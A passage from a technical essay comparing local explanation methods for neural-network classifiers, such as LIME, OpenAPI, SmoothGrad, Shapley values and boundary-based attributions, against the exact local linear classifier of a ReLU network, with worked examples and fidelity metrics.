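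The queries must be placed at random. With one feature, the queries 0, 1 and 2 might return log-odds of 0, 1 and 2, which fit a slope of 1 perfectly, but a zigzag function can pass through the same three points and have a slope of 5 at the input. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) proves more generally that for any finite set of fixed queries, there are two different ReLU networks with three hidden units each that give identical answers on all of them. OpenAPI avoids this problem by drawing its queries at random after the network is fixed, so a perfect fit to the wrong slope has probability zero.

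### Shrinking the cube

The check can reject a sample but cannot repair it. OpenAPI therefore repeats the whole procedure closer to the input:

1. Start with a cube of edge 1 centred on the input.
2. Draw $d+1$ points from the cube and query the classifier on each.
3. For each rival class, try to solve the $d+2$ equations from these points and the input.
4. If every system has a solution, average the weights over the rivals to get $D(c)$. Otherwise halve the edge and return to step 2.

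The same queries work for all the rival classes, because each query returns the probabilities of every class. If the input is not on a border between regions, some cube around it lies entirely inside its region, and repeatedly halving the cube eventually produces one that does. The procedure may succeed sooner, because only the sampled points have to be in the same region as the input.

In the worked network, one-eighth of the first square around (1, 0.5) lies across the border. All three random points fall outside that part with probability 0.875³, or about 0.67. The second square has an edge of 0.5 and touches the border only at a corner, so OpenAPI always finishes by the second attempt.

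With many features, nearly the whole cube has to be inside the region. An image of 784 pixels needs 785 random points per attempt. For a 50% chance that all of them fall in the region, each must fall in it with a probability of about 0.999.

Cong and colleagues tested ReLU networks with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 100 units. OpenAPI needed an average of 10.3 iterations for a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, and 10.8 for one trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For logistic model trees, which are decision trees with a linear classifier in each leaf, the averages were 6.0 on Fashion-MNIST and 8.6 on MNIST. Every run took fewer than 20 iterations.

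Each iteration makes 785 new queries, so one explanation takes about 8,100 or 8,500 queries on average, depending on the network. The LIME package's default for images is 1,000.

Ten or eleven iterations reduce the edge to about 0.002 or 0.001, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. Independent measurements suggest that this is about the right size. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) found that the average distance to the nearest border in MNIST networks stayed between roughly 0.4 and 1.5 divided by the number of units, which is 0.0008 to 0.003 for 484 hidden units. The cube's diagonal is much longer than its edge in 784 dimensions, but samples cross a border only if they move far enough towards it, and in any one direction the farthest of 785 random points typically moves about one edge length.

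If borders draw closer in proportion to the number of units, doubling the network adds only about one halving. The number of features matters much more. Cong and colleagues give the running time as

$$O\bigl(T \cdot C\,(d+2)^3\bigr)$$

for $T$ iterations and $C$ classes. The factor $C$ is largely avoidable, because the systems for different rivals have the same left-hand side and one factorisation can serve them all. The cubic term remains. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, so a single attempt takes 150,529 queries and on the order of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations.

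All this work recovers one linear region. According to *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019), queries can often identify a whole network, including its architecture, weights and biases.

### The same queries in LIME

LIME relies on the same kind of queries, but it accepts whatever linear formula fits them best, even when none fits exactly.

OpenAPI rejects the four queries (1, 0.5), (1.1, 0.5), (0.5, 1) and (1.1, 0.6). Fitting their log-odds by ordinary least squares, which is LIME's regression without the kernel and the penalty, gives weights of about (2.49, 3.54), whereas the exact weights are (2, 4) at three of the points and (3, 3) at the fourth. The surrogate's largest error is 0.03 in log-odds and its $R^2$ is 0.993, so it looks excellent by the usual measure of prediction fidelity.

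Least squares returns the exact weights with zero error if all the samples lie in the input's region and the regression has no penalty. OpenAPI rejects the sample if any error remains, while LIME spreads the error over the weights and reports them.

LIME cannot make its fit perfect just by shrinking its neighbourhood, because its ridge penalty pulls the weights away from the exact solution even when one exists. Cong and colleagues give a different reason, that numerical optimisers such as gradient descent do not reach exact solutions, but this does not apply to linear regression, which has a closed-form solution. If we removed the penalty, fitted the log-odds instead of the probability and required zero error, LIME would more or less become OpenAPI. In Cong and colleagues' experiments, OpenAPI came closer to the exact weights than LIME did, even when LIME was fitting log-odds.

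### What the guarantee assumes

The classifier has to be piecewise linear, which someone outside the service may be unable to confirm. A network with smooth activation functions has no region where the equations hold exactly, so OpenAPI would keep halving its sampling region without finding a solution.

The service must return probabilities at full precision. If it returns only a class label, there are no equations to solve. Rounding is more dangerous because the method can appear to succeed while giving a wrong explanation. Suppose the worked network's service rounds to two decimals. Once the square around (1, 0.5) is small enough, every query returns 0.95. The equations then have a solution with both weights equal to zero, and OpenAPI wrongly reports that neither feature matters. Tramèr and colleagues found in 2016 that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned high-precision values,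 but a user should check the service at hand.

Floating-point arithmetic also rounds, so in practice the equations only have to be solvable within some tolerance. A border crossing that changes the log-odds by less than that tolerance will go undetected. Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, measured how often this happens in a related test on raw outputs, which lengthens an interval for as long as the network still looks linear. In 64-bit arithmetic, none of the 14,400 accepted intervals crossed a border. In 32-bit arithmetic, 55 per cent did for networks with random weights and 44 per cent for trained ones. OpenAPI's failure rate could be quite different, because it moves away from borders while their procedure moves towards them, but caution is clearly needed with 32-bit outputs.

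The inputs have to be continuous. A service that accepts 8-bit images allows pixel values only in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004. By the tenth iteration the cube is smaller than that, so the only valid image in it is the original. Word counts and yes-or-no columns have the same problem from the start. A limited range is easier to deal with. If a pixel is already at 0, the user can restrict sampling to higher values, because the lemma requires a continuous distribution with some volume but not a full cube.

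Finally, the input must not lie on a border. Cong and colleagues note that OpenAPI may then fail to return a valid answer, so they cap it at 100 iterations. With few features, OpenAPI may return an answer anyway. At (1, 1) in the worked network, both neighbouring formulas give log-odds of 5. Each time OpenAPI draws three points, there is a one-in-four chance that they all land on the same side of the border. If they do, the check passes and the explanation is (2, 4) or (3, 3), depending on the side. With 784 features, the chance that every point lands on one side is negligible.

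## Deciding whether the exact local classifier is the right reference

When a surrogate's weights differ from those of the exact local classifier, the surrogate is wrong only if both are meant to describe the same thing. The exact local classifier describes the network inside one linear region. A doctor who asks whether a diagnosis depends on the patient's headache probably wants to know what the network would predict without it, and removing the headache from the record may move the input across many regions.

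### How much a small region matters

Linear regions can be tiny. In the MNIST networks of the last section, the nearest border is on average at most about 0.003 away, which is less than a change of one grey level in a single pixel.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that a single local explanation of a complex function gives no tangible information about the function unless we assume that the function is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. A weight of 2 means little to a user if it might be −5 at a nearby input. This objection applies less to the exact local classifier, because the inequalities that bound its region show where its weights hold. LIME provides nothing similar. But if the weights are guaranteed to hold only within 0.003 of the input, the guarantee is little help to a user interested in larger changes.

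A small region does less harm if the weights beyond its border are similar. Crossing one border normally switches one hidden unit. Let $\beta$ be the derivative of the log-odds with respect to that unit's output, and $A_{l,i}$ the weights of the sum entering the unit, as in the OpenBox derivation. Switching the unit off changes the exact weights from $D$ to

$$D - \beta A_{l,i}$$

In the worked network, switching off $h_2$ changes (2, 4) to (2, 4) + (1, −1) = (3, 3). In a network with hundreds of units, one such term may be small compared with $D$, although many crossings can add up. To decide whether the exact local classifier is the right reference, we therefore need to know how quickly the weights change with distance as well as how large the region is.

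The exact weights can change sign as the input changes. At the input (1, −2) only $h_2$ is on, the log-odds are $-x_1 + x_2 - 1 = -4$, and the network chooses the second class. The exact weight of $x_1$ is −1, so a small increase in $x_1$ makes the first class less likely. If $x_2$ stays at −2, $h_1$ switches on at $x_1 = 2$ and the weight of $x_1$ becomes 2. The network chooses the first class once $x_1$ exceeds 4.5. At $x_1 = 5$ the network's log-odds are 1, but the local formula gives −8.

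Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026) overlook this limit in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*. They claim that their method, which computes the same local classifier, lets developers adjust any feature value and get the precise change in output. But their equation holds only inside the region, so the claim fails once the change crosses a border that alters the formula. A user with a specific change in mind can run the network on the changed input, which gives the exact answer however large the change is.

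### When the decision boundary is in another region

"Why this class?" can also mean "which features keep the input on this side of the decision boundary?" A linear classifier's weights identify these features directly, because they are perpendicular to the boundary. A ReLU network's gradient is perpendicular to the surface where the local formula equals zero, but that surface may lie outside the region where the formula applies. The gradient may therefore not be perpendicular to any real boundary, as Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) point out in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*.

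This happens at (1, −2). The local formula equals zero on the line $x_2 = x_1 + 1$, which lies entirely outside the input's region. The nearest real boundary point is (1.7, −0.6), about 1.57 away, and the weights there are (2, 4). The weight of $x_1$ is −1 at the input and 2 at the boundary. At our usual input, (1, 0.5), the nearest boundary point is (0.7, −0.1). It lies in the same region as the input, so both references give (2, 4).

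Wang and colleagues propose two explanations based on the nearest boundary. The boundary-based saliency map is the gradient at the nearest boundary point. Boundary-based integrated gradients (BIG) averages the gradient along the straight line from that point to the input, then multiplies the average by the input minus that point. For (1, −2), about 52 per cent of the line has weights (2, 4) and the rest has (−1, 1), so the average is (0.57, 2.57). Multiplying by the difference (−0.7, −1.4) gives −0.4 for $x_1$ and −3.6 for $x_2$, which sum to the log-odds of −4. Wang and colleagues use the gradient of one class's logit, but with several classes only the difference between the two tied logits has a gradient perpendicular to the boundary.

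The ordinary gradient can still be a good substitute. Wang and colleagues show that if the gradient changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance from the input, it differs from the boundary's perpendicular by at most $\lambda$ times the distance to the boundary. On ImageNet photographs, the average difference was 8.48 for a standard ResNet50 and 0.41 for one trained to resist adversarial examples, which are small input changes designed to alter the prediction. These differences are not scaled by gradient size, so smaller gradients in the robust network could explain some of the drop.

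Finding the nearest boundary exactly is NP-hard for piecewise linear networks, so Wang and colleagues run several adversarial attacks and keep the closest example, which makes their reference an approximation. They also checked whether explanations fell inside hand-drawn boxes around the labelled objects. On the standard network, the gradient at the nearest boundary scored about the same as the ordinary gradient, and BIG scored higher. But the boxes show where people expect the evidence to be, so an accurate explanation of a network that recognises wolves by snow should score badly.

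### One function, several neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, put these disagreements into one framework. They show that eight popular methods all approximate the classifier near the input and differ only in the neighbourhood and the measure of error. For a classifier $f$, an input $x_0$ and a family $G$ of simple models, the explanation is

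$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\bigl[\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)\bigr]$$

where $\xi$ is random noise that perturbs the input and $\ell$ is a loss. The expected loss must be zero exactly when $f$ and $g$ agree throughout the neighbourhood. For losses that compare gradients, agreement up to a constant is enough.

SmoothGrad, for example, averages the gradient over copies of the input with Gaussian noise added. This average is the single set of weights with the smallest mean squared distance from those gradients. As the noise shrinks to zero, SmoothGrad becomes the ordinary gradient. C-LIME, a variant of LIME for continuous features, uses the same Gaussian noise but fits its weights to the classifier's outputs. Han and colleagues cite a proof that C-LIME and SmoothGrad converge to the same explanation.

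In the worked network the SmoothGrad weights are

$$3\,P(h_1 \text{ on})\,(1, 1) - P(h_2 \text{ on})\,(1, -1)$$

With a noise standard deviation of 0.5 around (1, 0.5), $h_1$ is on for 98.3 per cent of the copies and $h_2$ for 76.0 per cent. The table shows what several methods converge to with unlimited samples, no penalty and the log-odds as the target. In the LIME row, missing features are zero and the four possible masks have equal weight.

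| Method | Neighbourhood | Explanation at (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | noise shrinking to 0 | (2, 4) |
| SmoothGrad or C-LIME | noise of 0.5 | (2.19, 3.71) |
| SmoothGrad or C-LIME | noise of 1 | (1.93, 3.20) |
| LIME with masks | each feature kept or set to 0 | (2.25, 1.75) |

None of these results contains sampling error. The masked explanation even reverses the order of the features, partly because its weights measure the effect of removing a whole feature, while those of the other explanations measure the effect per unit.

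Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem for such explanations. For a classifier $f$ and a class $G$ of simple models, let $d(f, G)$ be the smallest worst-case loss over all inputs that any model in $G$ can achieve. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its maximum loss is at least $d(f, G)$. They prove this by finding an input where the explanation does badly and building a neighbourhood around it. The theorem rules out a universally best explanation, but users may not care about the neighbourhood built in the proof, so it doesn't show that all neighbourhoods are equally reasonable.

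In their experiments, they explained a life-expectancy network at 100 test points, then perturbed the features that each method had rated least important. If the explanation is good, this should barely change the prediction. When they set the features to zero, LIME and the other methods that mask or scale the input did best. When they added Gaussian noise, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. The best method therefore depended on the test perturbation, and using the exact local classifier as the reference for every method similarly favours the smallest neighbourhood.

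### When a surrogate has to recover the exact weights

Some disagreements are errors regardless of what the user wants to know. Han and colleagues propose a sanity check called model recovery. If the classifier belongs to the family of simple models, the method should return that classifier under some setting of its noise. For a linear classifier with continuous features, methods that add continuous noise pass this check, but masking methods such as LIME instead return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. Han and colleagues confirmed both results on a linear regression model.

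A ReLU network as a whole fails the condition of this check, but inside one region its log-odds are linear. A surrogate should therefore recover the exact weights if

- every sample lies in the input's region, and the samples vary in every direction;
- the surrogate uses the network's own features and fits the log-odds; and
- the fit minimises a valid loss without a penalty.

If these conditions hold and the surrogate's weights still differ from those of the exact local classifier, the surrogate is wrong. The no-free-lunch theorem does not make this error unavoidable, because a linear model can have zero loss within the region.

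Chu and colleagues could also defend OpenBox's exact local classifier as the reference when the samples leave the region, because it is the limit of SmoothGrad and C-LIME as their neighbourhoods shrink and it requires no choice of width. A surrogate with a wider neighbourhood may be useful, but its weights no longer describe what the network does at the input, so anyone who presents them should state the neighbourhood.

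Splitting the disagreement into two parts lets us keep the exact reference without treating every difference as a mistake. Let $w$ be the surrogate's weights, and let $w_N$ be the weights it would have with unlimited samples from its neighbourhood and no penalty. Then

$$w - D = (w - w_N) + (w_N - D)$$

The term $w - w_N$ is an error for any user. The term $w_N - D$ comes from the neighbourhood and is an error only if the user wanted the weights at the input. For C-LIME with noise of 0.5, this second term is (0.19, −0.29). The formula requires both sets of weights to be in the same units, so it doesn't apply directly to the masked version of LIME.

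### Exact Shapley values

A user may instead want to divide a prediction among the features. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, does this by adding the features one at a time and averaging each feature's contribution over all possible orders. Let $v(S)$ be the log-odds when the features in the set $S$ keep their values and the others are replaced. With $n$ features, feature $i$ receives

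$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \not\ni i} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The replacement values may come from a fixed baseline or from a probability distribution. If they come from a distribution, $v(S)$ is an average. The values of $v(S)$ have no meaning until the user specifies where the replacement values come from.

For the worked network at (1, 0.5), with a baseline of (0, 0), we need four evaluations:

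| Features kept | Input to the network | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | −1 |
| x₁ | (1, 0) | 1 |
| x₂ | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| both | (1, 0.5) | 3 |

Adding $x_1$ to the baseline raises the log-odds by 2, and adding it after $x_2$ raises them by 2.5, so its Shapley value is the average, 2.25. The two contributions of $x_2$ are 1.5 and 2, so its value is 1.75. The two values sum to 4, the total rise in the log-odds.

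The exact weights (2, 4) make $x_2$ twice as important as $x_1$, but the exact Shapley values make $x_1$ slightly more important. Both are correct, because the weights give the effect of a small change, while the Shapley values divide the difference from the baseline between the features. With only two features, the equal-weight LIME fit matches the Shapley values, but this doesn't generally hold with more features.

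According to Villani and McBurney, if every masked input stays in the input's region, a feature's Shapley value is its exact weight multiplied by the difference between the feature and its baseline. With the baseline (0, 0), this formula would give (2, 2), but it fails because the masked input (0, 0.5) lies across a border. With a baseline of (0.8, 0.2), every masked input stays in the region, and the Shapley values are 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 and 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, so changing the baseline makes $x_2$ the more important feature again.

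Some researchers regard this dependence on distant inputs as a defect. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, consider a model that uses features 1 and 2 when feature 6 is at most zero, and features 3 and 4 otherwise. All the features are independent. For an input with feature 6 below zero, features 3 and 4 have no effect on the local formula, yet they can have non-zero Shapley values. Half of the orders add feature 3 before feature 6, when the average still includes cases that use feature 3. Its Shapley value is therefore

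$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,P(X_6 > 0)\; a_3\,\bigl(x_3 - \mathbb{E}[X_3]\bigr)$$

where $a_3$ is its coefficient in the unused formula. Amoukou and Brunel prove a general version for box-shaped regions and independent features.

ReLU regions are rarely boxes, but the worked network shows the same effect. At (−1, 0.5) both units are off and the exact weights are (0, 0), while the Shapley values with a baseline of (0, 0) are −0.75 and 0.75. Calling these nonzero values an error seems too harsh, because raising $x_2$ to 0.5 would have switched on $h_1$ if lowering $x_1$ from zero to −1 had not kept it off. The Shapley values reflect these opposing effects, which do not appear in the local weights. Amoukou and Brunel's criticism is stronger against readers who take Shapley values to describe the local formula.

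Shapley values are also hard to compute exactly. Calculating them directly from the definition takes $2^n$ evaluations of the network for a single baseline, or about a billion for 30 features, so the values people see for most networks are themselves estimates.

### Paths and sufficient features

The exact weights add up contributions from all the active hidden units, and some of these may cancel. Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, separate the contributions by choosing a connected set of active units, called a path, and computing the linear formula for those units alone. At (1, 0.5) in the worked network, the path through $h_1$ has weights (3, 3) and the path through $h_2$ has weights (−1, 1), which add up to the exact explanation, (2, 4).

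Lim and colleagues give an example in which the full local weights are (−2, 0), while one path gives $x_2$ a weight of 1 and another gives it −1. They prefer the path that favours the predicted class, and call the full explanation inconsistent because it mixes evidence for both classes. But a small change in $x_2$ does not affect this network's output, and only the full weights show this. A path is an exact reference for what the selected units contribute, but selecting units that support the prediction will produce a one-sided account.

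Lim and colleagues also ran tests on VGG-16, an image classifier. In the insertion test, which adds pixels in order of their rated importance, path explanations scored 0.936 and the exact local weights scored 0.822, the lowest of the seven methods. The low score is a reason not to use the exact weights to rank pixels for removal or insertion, but it is weak evidence that they misdescribe the network near the original image, because the test makes far larger changes to the image.

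A provably sufficient feature set instead identifies features that guarantee the predicted class, whatever values the others take within stated ranges. At (1, 0.5), if both features can range from 0 to 1, fixing either one guarantees the first class. If the lower limit is −0.2, fixing $x_1$ still works, but fixing $x_2$ does not, because the log-odds at (−0.2, 0.5) are −0.1. If the lower limit is −1, both must be fixed. A sufficient set gives no weights, and proving that one is sufficient means showing that no allowed combination of the free features' values changes the class, which can take a great deal of computation in a large network.

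### Smooth activations and attention

Many current networks, including most large language models, are not piecewise linear. Their activation functions curve everywhere, and their attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input. The derivative of the log-odds at the input is still exact. For a small change $\delta$,

$$z(x + \delta) = z(x) + \nabla z(x) \cdot \delta + O(\lVert \delta \rVert^2)$$

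but in general there is no surrounding region where the error term disappears. A surrogate of the log-odds can approach the derivative as its neighbourhood shrinks, but it has no finite neighbourhood where a perfect fit is guaranteed.

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) shows how to write a language model's computation for one input as a matrix multiplication. The method freezes the scale factors in the normalisation layers, the nonlinear factors in the activations and the attention weights at their values for that input, which makes the rest of the computation linear. Golden calls the resulting matrix the detached Jacobian. Multiplying it by the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the words, reproduces the model's output embedding with a relative error of about $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit arithmetic. In a later version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large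 Language Models*, the error is below $10^{-13}$ in double precision.

A linear function can reproduce a network's output exactly at one input and still mispredict how the output changes nearby. The activation function Swish, $u \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(u)$, is an example. At $u = 1$ its output is 0.731 and its derivative is 0.928. Treating the sigmoid as a constant gives a slope of 0.731, which reproduces the output exactly because $0.731 \times 1 = 0.731$. When $u$ increases to 1.1, the output rises by 0.094. The derivative predicts a rise of 0.093, but the frozen slope predicts only 0.073. This difference doesn't arise in a ReLU, because the frozen factor is 0 or 1 and stays constant near the input.

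Golden acknowledges that the reconstruction holds only at the exact input and that the matrix can be very different a short distance away. So the title's phrase "locally linear" promises more than the construction provides. Reproducing one output also leaves the matrix undetermined, because infinitely many matrices map a given non-zero vector to a given output. In the activation SwiGLU, for instance, the output is a product of three factors,

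$$(Wx) \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(Wx) \cdot (Zx)$$

Golden freezes the first two. Freezing the last two would reproduce the output equally well and give a different matrix.

Users of a language model usually want to know how its output would change if a word were missing or different. Golden argues that the neighbourhood matters less for language models because real inputs are discrete words, but the detached Jacobian gives no guarantee about word changes either. For these questions, the exact reference is the model's output on the edited text, or Shapley values over a stated set of edits. Han and colleagues similarly recommend masking methods when the features are binary.

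### Matching the reference to the question

| The user's question | Exact reference | What the user must specify |
|---|---|---|
| How does a small change in each feature affect the log-odds? | exact local classifier, or the derivative in a smooth network | the two classes |
| What is the average effect over a wider neighbourhood? | average gradient over that neighbourhood | the distribution of changes |
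| What is the smallest change that alters the class? | nearest point on the decision boundary | how to measure distance |
| What happens if a feature takes a particular new value? | the network's output on the changed input | the new value |
| How much did each feature contribute to the difference from a typical case? | exact Shapley values | the baseline or distribution |
| What did particular hidden units contribute? | weights of the path through them | the units |
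| Which features are enough to guarantee the class? | provably sufficient feature set | the ranges of the other features |

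## Measuring fidelity against the exact explanation

A user can check a surrogate against the exact local classifier by subtracting one set of weights from the other, but this makes sense only if both sets describe the same features and the same output. With LIME's default settings, the features and the output both differ.

### Putting both explanations in the same units

The exact weight $D_i$ is the change in log-odds per unit of feature $i$. With binning turned off, the LIME package standardises each column before the fit, so its weights give the change per standard deviation. Dividing each LIME weight by its column's standard deviation restores the original units.

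A masking surrogate measures the effect of replacing a feature's value $x_i$ with some other value $r_i$. As long as the altered inputs stay in the input's region, the matching exact quantity for a single feature is $D_i(x_i - r_i)$. For a patch $P$ of pixels it is

$$\sum_{i \in P} D_i\,(x_i - r_i)$$

In the worked network, LIME with masks converged to (2.25, 1.75) at the input (1, 0.5), which seems to reverse the order of the features. Dividing each coefficient by the amount masking changes its feature (1 and 0.5) gives (2.25, 3.5), much closer to the exact (2, 4). The remaining difference arises because some masked inputs lie outside the input's region. With quartile bins, there is no fixed conversion factor, because switching a bin off replaces the value with a random one from another bin, so it is easier to turn the binning off.

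The surrogate and the exact explanation must also explain the same output. For two classes and a very small neighbourhood, a surrogate fitted to the probability has weights $p(1-p)D$, so we could recover $D$ by dividing by $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.045 at (1, 0.5). In a wider neighbourhood, $p$ varies from sample to sample, so no single factor is right. With three or more classes, the probability of one class also combines its comparisons with every other class. Refitting the surrogate to $\log(p_a/p_b)$ for the two classes in question avoids both problems and needs no extra queries, because the classifier has already returned the probabilities.

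### Comparing predictions

The usual score for a surrogate is the local $R^2$,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2}{\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - \bar f\bigr)^2}$$

where $f$ is the classifier's output, $g$ the surrogate's, $\pi_x$ the sample weights and $\bar f$ the weighted mean of $f$. Some papers report the root mean squared error (RMSE) instead, which is in the units of the output. The prediction gap, $|f(x) - g(x)|$, measures the error at the input alone. It does not depend on the slopes at all, since a surrogate with any weights can have a gap of zero if its intercept is right.

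To see how $R^2$ can mislead, take a ReLU network whose log-odds are

$$z = 10x_2 - x_1 + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$$

At the input (−0.1, 0.5) the exact weights are (−1, 10). If $x_1$ becomes positive, its weight changes to 2. Suppose the surrogate is fitted to five equally weighted samples: the input itself and the four points reached by moving one feature up or down by 1. The log-odds are 5.1 at the input, 6.8 and 6.1 after raising and lowering $x_1$, and 15.1 and −4.9 after raising and lowering $x_2$. Least squares gives weights of (0.35, 10) with an $R^2$ of 0.989, even though the weight on $x_1$ has the wrong sign. The exact weights have a lower $R^2$ of 0.971 on the same samples, even with the best possible intercept.

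The score is high because $x_1$ accounts for little of the variation in the output. If the sampled features are uncorrelated, moving one weight by $e_i$ from its least-squares value lowers $R^2$ by

$$\frac{e_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_i)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

so a feature with a small effect can have almost any weight, including one of the wrong sign, at little cost to the score. If features are correlated, errors in their weights can cancel, as in the duplicate-column example, and the cost may be zero.

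Recent papers still rely on these scores. In *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation*, Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026) explain a ReLU network that detects power-system faults from three currents and three voltages. They argue that a high local $R^2$ means that LIME's coefficients represent the network's local behaviour well. The example above shows why this does not follow. Their network has only six inputs and 192 hidden units, so they could have tested the claim directly with one backward pass per prediction. The near-perfect fidelity of 1.00 that they report is for SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values. Their formula checks whether a prediction's SHAP values add up to the prediction. SHAP is designed to produce this total, and the score would stay the same if the method divided the total among the wrong features.

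A low $R^2$ is also hard to interpret. In a ReLU network of any depth, a linear model of the log-odds is exact inside the input's region, so a low score may only mean that the neighbourhood covers several regions. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports that the $R^2$ of linear LIME falls steeply as the explained network gets deeper, and concludes that linear models are fundamentally incapable of approximating deep networks. That conclusion is too strong for ReLU networks, because the score may fall only because the neighbourhood covers more regions.

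Replacing the linear surrogate with a more flexible one raises the fidelity score but does not show whether the weights are right. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) introduces HF-LIME, which combines a nonlinear surrogate with a different sampling method, and reports a significantly lower RMSE than LIME's on every dataset and classifier tested. But a nonlinear surrogate has no single set of weights to compare with $D$. RMSE also tends to fall when the neighbourhood shrinks, because the output varies less within a smaller one.

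Averaging over a neighbourhood can hide errors where the user needs the explanation. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) measures the average error over the whole neighbourhood and, separately, the error on the part that the explanation's features pick out. LIME did better than the paper's own explainers on the first measure, but the ranking changed on the second. Allowing LIME more features did not reliably help.

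### Comparing weights

Once the units match, the simplest measure of coefficient fidelity is the L1 distance,

$$\lVert w - D \rVert_1 = \sum_i |w_i - D_i|$$

The distance is zero only if every weight is right. A distance of 5 might be small for one network and large for another, so it helps to divide by $\lVert D \rVert_1$. An explanation of all zeros then scores 1, and any explanation that scores above 1 is further from the exact explanation than all zeros would be.

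Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores length:

$$\cos(w, D) = \frac{w \cdot D}{\lVert w \rVert\,\lVert D \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity ignores positive scaling, so it is useful when the two explanations differ by an unknown positive factor, such as the $p(1-p)$ above. However, a few large weights can dominate it. With many features, even a modest value is far from chance, since two random directions in 784 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero.

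Users who look only at the first few bars of a chart may care most about top-$k$ overlap. Let $T_k(w)$ be the $k$ features with the largest absolute weights. Then

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|T_k(w) \cap T_k(D)|}{k}$$

Picking $k$ of $n$ features at random gives an average overlap of $k/n$. With $k = 5$, a score of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance when $n$ is 10, but well above chance when $n$ is 784. Stricter versions count a shared feature only if its sign or its position in the ranking also matches.

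The table applies these measures to the five-sample example. The $R^2$ column gives each set of weights the best possible intercept.

| Weights | R² | Cosine | L1 distance | L1 ÷ ‖D‖₁ | Correct signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares surrogate (0.35, 10) | 0.989 | 0.991 | 1.35 | 0.12 | 1 of 2 |
| Exact weights halved (−0.5, 5) | 0.735 | 1.000 | 5.5 | 0.50 | 2 of 2 |
| Exact weights (−1, 10) | 0.971 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 2 |

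All three choose $x_2$ as the top feature. Neither the surrogate's cosine of 0.991 nor its $R^2$ reveals that one of its signs is wrong. The L1 distance is larger for the halved weights than for the surrogate, even though the halved weights have the right signs and proportions. I would therefore want at least a relative distance and a count of wrong signs among the leading features.

L1 distance, cosine and top-$k$ overlap all depend on the units of the features. Recording height in centimetres instead of metres shrinks its weight by a factor of 100, so an error in that weight barely affects the result. Multiplying both sets of weights by each feature's standard deviation makes the comparison fairer. This rescaling matters less for pixels on a common scale.

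### Altering the most important features

A feature-alteration test avoids comparing weights. It changes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures what happens to the prediction. Chu and colleagues use two scores. If $x^{(k)}$ is the input after altering its top $k$ features, the change of prediction probability (CPP) is

$$\mathrm{CPP} = \bigl|p_c(x) - p_c(x^{(k)})\bigr|$$

and the number of label-changed instances (NLCI) is the number of inputs for which the network now predicts a different class. A good ranking should produce large changes with few alterations.

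Because this test alters features by a large amount, it can favour a different ranking from the exact weights. At (1, 0.5) in the worked network, the weights are (2, 4), so $x_2$ ranks first. Setting $x_2$ to zero lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.73, but setting $x_1$ to zero lowers it to 0.62, so an explanation that wrongly gave $x_1$ the larger weight would do better on the test. Part of the reason is that $x_1$ starts further from zero, so even within one region the ranking for this test should use $|D_i x_i|$ instead of $|D_i|$. In images with black backgrounds, setting a background pixel to zero changes nothing, however large its weight, because the pixel is already zero.

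CPP is also insensitive when the network is very confident. Lowering the log-odds from 12 to 6 changes the probability by only about 0.002. NLCI changes only when an input crosses the decision boundary.

Even whether a high score means a large or small change in predictions needs checking. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) reports a fidelity of 0.984 for LIME on a neural network after removing LIME's top 3 features, and 0.734 after removing 82. The paper interprets the decline as evidence that the top 3 are important. But it also interprets a score of about 0.62 on another model as a moderate change in predictions. If lower scores mean larger changes, then removing the three supposedly important features barely affected the network.

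### Recovering the features of sparse models

"Why Should I Trust You?", the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, tested the method's explanations against known answers. The test used two sets of 2,000 product reviews, one of books and one of DVDs, each split into 1,600 reviews for training and 400 for testing. The classifiers were a sparse logistic regression and a decision tree, trained on each set to label reviews as positive or negative and restricted to using at most ten words for any review. The words a classifier used for a review were the gold features. LIME returned up to ten words for each test review and was scored on recall, the share of the gold features that its words included.

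With 15,000 samples per explanation, LIME's average recall was above 90 per cent for both classifiers on both datasets. The experiment compared LIME with a gradient method, which fits a smooth approximation to the whole classifier and takes its gradient, and a greedy method, which removes the most influential words one at a time. The greedy method did about as well as the gradient method on logistic regression but much worse on decision trees, where removing a single word often doesn't change the prediction.

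This is good evidence that LIME can find the relevant words when a model uses few of them. But recall does not measure whether the weights are correct, so an explanation could list all ten words with the wrong signs and still score 100 per cent. The decision trees could not be used to test the weights anyway, because a tree's output is constant within each leaf, so its gradient there is zero.

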